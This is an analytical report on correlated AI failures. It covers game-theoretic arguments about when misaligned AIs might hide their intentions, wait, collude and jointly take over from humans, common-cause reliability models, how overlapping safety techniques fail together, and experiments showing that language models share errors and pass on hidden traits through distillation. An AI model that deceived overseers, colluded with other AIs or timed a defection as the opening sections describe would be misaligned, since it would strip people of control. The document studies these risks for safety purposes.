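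Another participant pointed out that a sudden takeover doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An AI system needs to be able to take over, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three abilities could improve gradually, but if the system can deceive people and judge its chances before it is able to take over, its first serious attempt may succeed. A mutiny can surprise a ship's captain in the same way, even if morale has been falling steadily for months, because the crew keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

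The critic accepted the mutiny example but thought that people would see smaller deceptions long before a mutiny. Humans are often dishonest for less than the chance to overthrow a government, and an AI system in charge of a company might embezzle its money. The critic gave rough probabilities for several kinds of warning, assuming that progress was gradual and that the problem was still unsolved when AI systems became capable of each kind of harm.

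| Warning | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| Deception that mainly damages trust or a company's reputation | 95% |
| An act comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage that makes headlines | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

So even the critic thought a failed takeover was an unlikely form of warning. The critic thought an embezzling AI might make people much more careful if it led experts to agree, while the participant who raised the mutiny example expected only a moderate response.

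In his talk, Christiano says that the answer depends partly on the systems' goals. If controlling one computer for thirty seconds is enough to meet some systems' goals, those systems will cause small, local failures, which would be valuable evidence. But if developers then train systems not to repeat each failure, a system might learn to behave well, or it might learn to misbehave only on a scale too large for anyone to correct. He thought it very unclear which it would learn.

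Penalties create a similar problem. In the worked case, a system with an even chance of success wouldn't risk a loss of 9 for a gain of 1, but it would take the risk if the loss were half the gain. Heavy penalties therefore prevent many weak attempts, which is good in itself, but those attempts are also the most likely to expose the danger while people can still deal with it.

### The case that many AIs are safer than one

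The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour a world with many superintelligent AIs over a world with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be aligned. People may also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do in international politics.

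This argument assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If they all descend from one model, a large population gives people the same 10% chance as a single AI. But independence helps people only if misalignment is fairly rare. In the example, 60 of the 100 systems are enough to take over, and with about 90 expected to be misaligned, there would almost certainly be enough. The ten or so aligned systems could still speak up for people, but probably couldn't stop the rest. If each system instead had a 50% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least 60 were misaligned would be about 3% with independent systems, compared with 50% if they were all alike.

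Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, and that one AI might eliminate its rivals before any balance forms. In their simplest model, the leading AI wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than a rival needs to catch up and then prepare a defence. For example, if the attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence will be ready on day 18, but one that is 60 days behind will be too late.

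Conflicting goals could also make misaligned AIs expose one another. Suppose each wants the whole future for itself, so it has to defeat humanity and then every other AI. Its overall chance is roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competitors, counting itself. Say it starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of competitors grows by half, waiting six years raises its overall chance to between 5% and 6%, so it should wait. If the growth rates are swapped, waiting a year reduces its overall chance to 0.75%, so it should attack immediately. In that case, there would be a stream of early attacks, nearly all of which would fail, and people would have plenty of warning.

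An alliance between AIs could be hard to maintain. Suppose two AIs each get a payoff of 50 if they both wait and grow stronger, and 20 if they both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each AI then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only because attacking alone pays one point more than waiting together. If it paid 49 instead of 51, waiting together would be an equilibrium and the alliance could hold.

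People could try to widen such divisions by rewarding AI systems that confess or inform on others. Similarity between systems makes coordination easier, but it would also make a confession more useful, because researchers could find out where one system's training went wrong and recall every copy.

The timing of the reward matters, though. If people can reward an informer only when the takeover fails, a reward of 10 raises the chance of success a system needs before it will join from 90% to 95%, but a system that is sure of success will still join. A reward that the system receives in advance, and would keep whoever won, could remove the temptation to join if it was worth more than *B*. In either case, the system has to believe that people will keep their word. AI systems have no legal rights they could use to enforce a bargain, and a frightened public might not want a system known to be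 misaligned to keep running.

Misaligned AIs that disagree with one another might still agree to exclude humans. Native American tribes have some legal protection today partly because other minorities would feel threatened if the government took it away. At other times, European powers made alliances with one another that excluded Native Americans. Misaligned AIs might likewise find humans easy to exclude, since doing so would set no precedent for excluding another AI. The AIs might also form only a few factions. If each company's base model determines the values of all its copies, a world with millions of systems could have only three to ten factions. In the worked example, if four base models had 25 copies each, a takeover would need agreement among three parties rather than sixty.

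Carlsmith accepts that other powerful AIs may prevent any single one from dominating, but thinks relying on them creates a wider danger. He calls a situation a "global vulnerability condition" when people stay in power only because their restrictions on AI systems work, or because the systems choose not to seek power despite a real chance of success. A single dominant AI is the extreme case. Using many AIs to check one another avoids that case, but leaves people vulnerable if the AIs cooperate, or if each separately stops taking instructions.

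He doesn't think this makes a joint takeover easy to account for, because one has to explain why all the necessary systems are misaligned, how they coordinate, and why they prefer this deal to one that leaves people with a real share of power. He also suggests having systems without long-term goals do some of the checking, since they would have less to gain from a takeover.

### Which assumptions matter most

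The argument for joint defection is strongest if the misaligned share of AI systems is larger than a takeover requires and a successful takeover would satisfy the goals of all the misaligned systems. Both conditions are easier to meet if the systems have similar origins. The argument that having many AI systems protects people is strongest if alignment varies between developers and the misaligned systems have incompatible goals. Which of these conditions hold depends on what training produces, so game theory can't settle the disagreement.

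The order in which abilities develop also matters. Systems that can recognise a hopeless attempt to defect before they can make a successful one will tend to wait, and people may then see only minor deceptions. If systems become ambitious before they have good judgement, or if waiting lets rivals overtake them, some will act too soon. Monitoring their communications would make it harder for them to reach an agreement, though they could still respond to the same public event.

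Coordination is less important if each system would defect for its own reasons, but then something else has to explain why they defect at about the same time. Carlsmith notes that if the failures are spread over a long period, people have more opportunity to catch one before the next. Suppose three companies' models each defect once, at independent random times during a year. The chance that all three defect within seven days of each other is about 0.1%. If people need 90 days to detect and correct the first defection, the chance that both of the others defect within that time is about 15%.

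## Probability models: how shared causes defeat redundancy

The 0.1% figure for three companies' models assumes that each defects at its own random time. This assumption matters far more when there are more systems. Suppose ten systems each have a probability of 0.01 of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a day would be about 20 million times the age of the universe.

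Engineers rely on this arithmetic when they use redundancy, which means installing several systems that can each do the same job. The arithmetic is badly wrong if something can make the systems fail together.

### Failures with a shared cause

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most common way to allow for shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a system's failures that have a cause in common with the other systems. If each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail is roughly

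β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes all the systems fail, and the second is the chance that they all fail by coincidence. If *p* is 0.01 and a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is too small to matter. All ten systems now fail together about once every three years.

The number of systems appears only in the second term, so extra systems soon help very little. The probability that all systems fail together is about 0.0011 with two systems and 0.0010 with three, and going from three systems to ten barely lowers it further. To make joint failure much rarer, engineers have to reduce β or make each system more reliable.

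They often choose β with a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has one with 37 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a value between 0.5% and 10%, depending partly on the type of equipment. An older checklist by Humphreys allows values from 0.1% to 30%. In the example, that range would put the probability of joint failure between 0.00001 and 0.003. Both checklists depend on expert judgement about industrial equipment, so they are little help in choosing a value for AI agents that run on the same model.

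Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, which starts the failure, and a coupling factor, which exposes several systems to it. If a faulty model update stops ten companies' agents, the fault is the root cause and the companies' use of the same model is the coupling factor. More testing would make faulty updates rarer. If the companies installed updates on different days, the others might learn of the first failure in time to avoid their own, even if faulty updates were just as common.

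The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every system. In practice, a faulty update might not disable agents that some companies had set up differently. If the update gave each of the ten systems an independent 90% chance of failing, all ten would fail only about 35% of the time.

### Problems that every system finds hard

Systems with no component in common can still fail together because they find the same problems hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine all the programs that programmers might write from one specification. For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If people pick two of the programs at random and give them the same random input,

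P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. That requires the variance to be zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of ten systems fails with probability 0.9 on a hard input and 0.001 on any other. Each system fails on about 1% of inputs overall. But on a hard input, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so they fail together on about 0.35% of inputs.

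If one system fails, each of the others then has an 81% chance of failing on the same input. A majority vote would barely help, because at least six of the ten systems fail on 0.998% of inputs, compared with 0.999% for a single system.

This calculation gives all ten systems the same input. Redundant computers on an aircraft work that way, but a freight agent and a payment agent handle different requests. If each system received its own random inputs, the probability that all ten failed at once would return to about 10⁻²⁰, despite their shared weakness. The weakness can cause a simultaneous failure only if something, such as a cyberattack or a date that their software can't handle, triggers it in all the systems at about the same time.

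Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the vote to fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but they need 17 if some inputs are harder than others. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 is wrong 83% of the time.

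Some combinations of systems, though, fail together even less often than independent systems would. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, for example, so people who know each system's weaknesses may be able to choose such a combination.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice, so they made up their examples. The best-known experiment on the question is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another.

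Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

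Some students made the same mistakes. For example, several forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap well, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. One pair of programs, written at different universities, failed together 325 times.

But a shared fault didn't always cause many shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused dozens of failures in each program, but it made two or more programs fail on the same case only eight times. Finding the same flaw in two AI systems is therefore a reason to worry about joint failure, but it doesn't show how often they would fail together.

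The experiment annoyed some supporters of combining separately written programs to get very reliable software. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their programs before the 200-case check, and that these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A team led by Eckhardt at NASA later tested for it, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also found that failures were not independent. This is a strong reply to the complaint about method,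 but the reply to the complaint about program size is weaker, since it was mainly that the critics' programs were small too.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when its programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a program has also failed if it gives no answer when it should. Their definition is more useful for simultaneous AI failures, because if every agent at a port stops working properly, it hardly matters whether they all made the same mistake.

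The experiment is good evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't suggest that everything would fail at once. In every test case, at least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

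### Why similar safeguards add little

AI developers also use redundancy when they combine safety techniques, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between.

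| Number of safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | All fail, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If only a tenth of failures are shared, the ten mediocre safeguards are about as good as the single better one.

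Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as other techniques. Suppose a company already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second safeguard that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

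They then assess seven techniques. Three fit easily into how companies already train models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without acting on its own.

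| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
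| AI systems collude with one another | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

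In this analysis, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, and human ratings share all of them except collusion. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than three separate layers would give. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because they share only the last weakness listed. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both.

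The paper's reasoning about layers of protection around AI systems also applies across companies. If ten developers all rely on the three techniques that fit current training, a tendency to fake good behaviour could get past the safeguards at all ten, even if they share no code or data.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They deliberately chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which explains some of the overlap. A technique also counts as vulnerable to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing in it, so two techniques could share the same weaknesses on this list and still fail on different occasions, like the programs that confused angles with their cosines.

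### When failures cause more failures

Zio (2025) gives the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America as an example of a cascade. When components share a load, the failure of one can increase the load on the rest and make them more likely to fail.

A simple branching model, like those epidemiologists use for outbreaks, shows how far a cascade might spread. Here *R* is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, not response time. The first failure causes *R* others on average, those cause *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − *R*). That is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

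At *R* = 1, each round is on average as large as the one before, and the average total has no limit. Above 1, the rounds tend to grow. If *R* is 2 and each round takes 30 seconds, the twentieth round comes ten minutes after the start and has about a million failures on average. A real cascade would slow down as it ran out of systems to affect or as people cut the connections.

Even when *R* is above 1, most cascades may stop by themselves because, by chance, the first few failures cause no others. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of cascades die out when *R* is 1.1. Five incidents in a row would all stay small about 38% of the time. A run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that a large one can't happen.

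*R* depends partly on how closely systems are connected. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of a power cut that causes internet outages, which then cause more power cuts. They argue that AI systems with more connections to other systems are more likely to spread harm in this way.

Checks between systems can reduce *R*. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest checkpoints that would let an AI planner act on a model's output only after the output passed certain tests. If *R* were 1.2 and such checks stopped a third of the failures from spreading, *R* would fall to 0.8, and one initial failure would result in an average of five failures, counting the first.

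Faster responses also lower *R*. If a faulty agent causes two further failures an hour, *R* is 0.5 when people stop it after 15 minutes and 1.5 when they take 45 minutes. In an emergency that affects many systems, engineers would be busy, so *R* would probably rise.

A common cause and a cascade can also make each other worse. If a faulty update disables 100 systems and *R* is 0.9, an average of 1,000 systems fail in total. The update alone would have disabled only 100, and a cascade without it would have stayed small.

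### What the models leave out

All these calculations depend on numbers that the models can't provide. The beta-factor example gives a joint probability of 0.001 because it assumes that a tenth of failures have a shared cause, and the model can't show whether a tenth is realistic. The same is true of the proportion of hard inputs and of *R*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini say in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different programs clearly improves reliability, but that experts disagree about how much. Researchers have started to measure this for AI. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among AI-written programs gave less than half the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

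Very rare failures are especially difficult to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Aviation regulators, for example, want critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years for one system.

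A million copies of an AI agent could complete those hours in about four months. Their record could provide plenty of evidence about ordinary faults, but very little about a trigger that occurs once in ten years and affects every copy, because they would all be running during the same four months.

None of these models accounts for strategic behaviour either. They treat an AI system's failures as random faults, like a valve sticking. But misaligned systems waiting for a good opportunity could show no correlated failures during testing and then all defect on the same day, so an estimate of β or *R* from their earlier behaviour would be far too low.

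## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Probability models can't calculate their most important input, which is how often separately developed AI systems fail together. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving many language models (the text-producing systems behind most AI agents) the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

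Two models may agree often just because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. Two models that are each right half the time would both be right on only 25%. A rise in agreement over the years may therefore show only that models have improved.

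Hard questions also inflate agreement. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, systems with nothing else in common can fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them.

To exclude agreement on right answers, researchers can measure agreement conditional on error, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. With four options, two models that guess at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. Even unrelated models can match more often than that if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others.

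Goel and colleagues use chance-adjusted agreement instead:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always agree. For the two 90%-accurate models on four-option questions, expected agreement is about 81.3%, nearly all of it from shared right answers. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, they score 0.46. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

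### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

The largest early study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

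Pairs of models with the same developer or the same architecture (the basic design of the network) agreed more, but each similarity added only seven or eight percentage points on the Hugging Face data. Accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The models seem more likely to share an undisclosed origin than to match by coincidence. If they do, outsiders can't always tell a system's origin from its label.

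The same study simulated hiring. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews from 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole 20%.

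Goel and colleagues tested whether the overlap grows as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both tests, chance-adjusted agreement was higher among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend.

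### Open-ended answers

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how close the lists were. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

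For comparison, randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. A smaller effect remained, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

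Neither study has a comparable set of human answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the models' metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The similarity is real but weak evidence about failure, because two companies can publish nearly the same slogan without anything going wrong.

### Results for newer models

Tests on more recent models still find large overlaps in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Among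 five smaller models, which made more errors, the correlation was only 0.20.

A panel's effective number of independent members falls quickly as correlation rises. If *n* models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For the three models above, the formula gives 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. Adding more similar models could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a few of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements.

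Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. But if the first two err independently and the third is wrong exactly when they are both right or both wrong, each pair is still uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong one time in four.

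Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but its direction is worrying because most studies report only on pairs of models and so may underestimate how often many models fail together.

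Chen's results also suggest that multiple-choice tests understate how often every model fails the same question. When the models chose answers from a list on a graduate-level science test, at least one model got each question right. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model failed on 12.7% of them. If 67 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right by luck, but an AI dispatcher routing a shipment has no list of options to guess from.

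### When one model checks another

A company might use a second developer's model to check its agents, hoping that the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out what determines whether this works. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

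Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Both will then accept about 13% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to about 11%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 20% reduces it to just under 10%. In this example, improving the models' accuracy helps more than making their errors less correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues found similar results in 15 models with publicly available weights, using tools that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

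A checker may also be lenient towards models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others, and even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were like their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

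### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

The strongest challenge to these findings comes from Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, who compared 395 models on 27,842 questions. Median chance-adjusted agreement was 0.498, which looks like heavy overlap. Zinner then estimated how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, and calculated each model's chance of failing it. The median correlation in the failures that this didn't explain was −0.018. The two figures measure different things, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but almost nothing remained for a typical pair. (Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be included.)

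A second test used ten models and 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, Zinner found a small dependence of 0.068 between models from different families. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the groups made by the same company.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, had already reanalysed the leaderboard answers that Kim and colleagues used. After they adjusted for question difficulty, the correlations shrank a great deal and some became slightly negative. But they also showed that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

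This kind of analysis infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same wrong date for a battle, the analysis would treat the question as very hard and miss the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors. In the Hugging Face data, the remaining pattern corresponded to who had made the models, not to the subject of the questions, so they concluded that some of the similarity there was real. They couldn't determine whether this was also true of HELM.

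It therefore matters a great deal whose performance defines a hard question.

| Study | Source of the difficulty estimate | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinner | The models under comparison | Median agreement score of 0.498 | Median leftover correlation of −0.018 |
| Jo and colleagues | The models under comparison | Strong positive correlations | Much weaker, some slightly negative |
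| Hossain and colleagues | Smaller models outside the comparison | Correlation of 0.465 among six advanced models | 0.467 |
| Kohli | Disagreement among 100 people | Accuracy 22 points below that of independent models | Difficulty explains 7–14% of the gap |

These results are compatible. Models share many wrong answers. Adjusting for question difficulty removes most of this overlap if difficulty is measured on those same models, but leaves much of it if difficulty is measured on people or weaker models. Questions that are hard only for advanced language models arguably expose a weakness those models share, and a person might catch the resulting errors.

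The unadjusted figures are often more relevant to simultaneous failure. If one input causes ten systems to fail, the damage is the same whether the input was hard or the systems shared a flaw. The adjusted figures are more useful for deciding how to respond. If difficulty fully explains the shared failures, replacing one company's model with another's of similar ability will help very little, and operators would do better to keep difficult cases away from automated systems.

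### Where the similarity comes from

Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so a mistake that is common online can enter many models. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and text written by other models as possible causes, but they can't check, because companies keep the details secret. Developers also copy one another's methods and choose between versions of a model by their scores on the same public benchmarks. A fault that no popular benchmark detects could therefore remain in every company's models.

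Some of the overlap may come from the benchmarks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed the same six of 46 science questions. Shared misconceptions could explain this, but so could faults in the questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the subject will appear to make the same mistake. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found a similar problem when they tested AI-written programs, and traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

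A few experiments change one thing at a time. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to test whether it would produce the high correlation between mistakes found in the most advanced models. The correlation instead fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But two versions of one base model that differed only in the random numbers used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar effect of shared origin in computer code. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, voting produced less than 30% of the gain that independent mistakes would have given. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

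Researchers may be able to detect that models work in similar ways without knowing the models' histories. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended requests. If two models' answers compress well together, they have structure in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, although the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

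Developers also train models on the output of other models, a practice known as distillation. This could pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who called this effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal, though the data never mentioned cats and a developer screening it for unwanted content would have found nothing to remove.

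The effect is much stronger when teacher and student have the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences. After training, a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. A student built on Meta's Llama named it in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between Qwen and OLMo and found no transfer in either direction. Ordinary text seems to carry hidden traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

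A hidden trait could therefore spread among models adapted from the same base model, even if each company screened its own data. The trait is less likely to reach a rival's model through training data made up of numbers, but developers mostly train on text.

### From shared answers to simultaneous failures

Every model in these experiments receives the same questions. Agents that do different jobs would also need a common trigger to fail together. Zinner tested one such trigger, instructions whose meanings seriously conflicted, and joint failure became about 4.3 times as common (uncertainty range 3.4 to 5.9). The conflict was deliberately severe, so the result shows that a common input can make different models fail together, but not how often models would encounter such an input in use.

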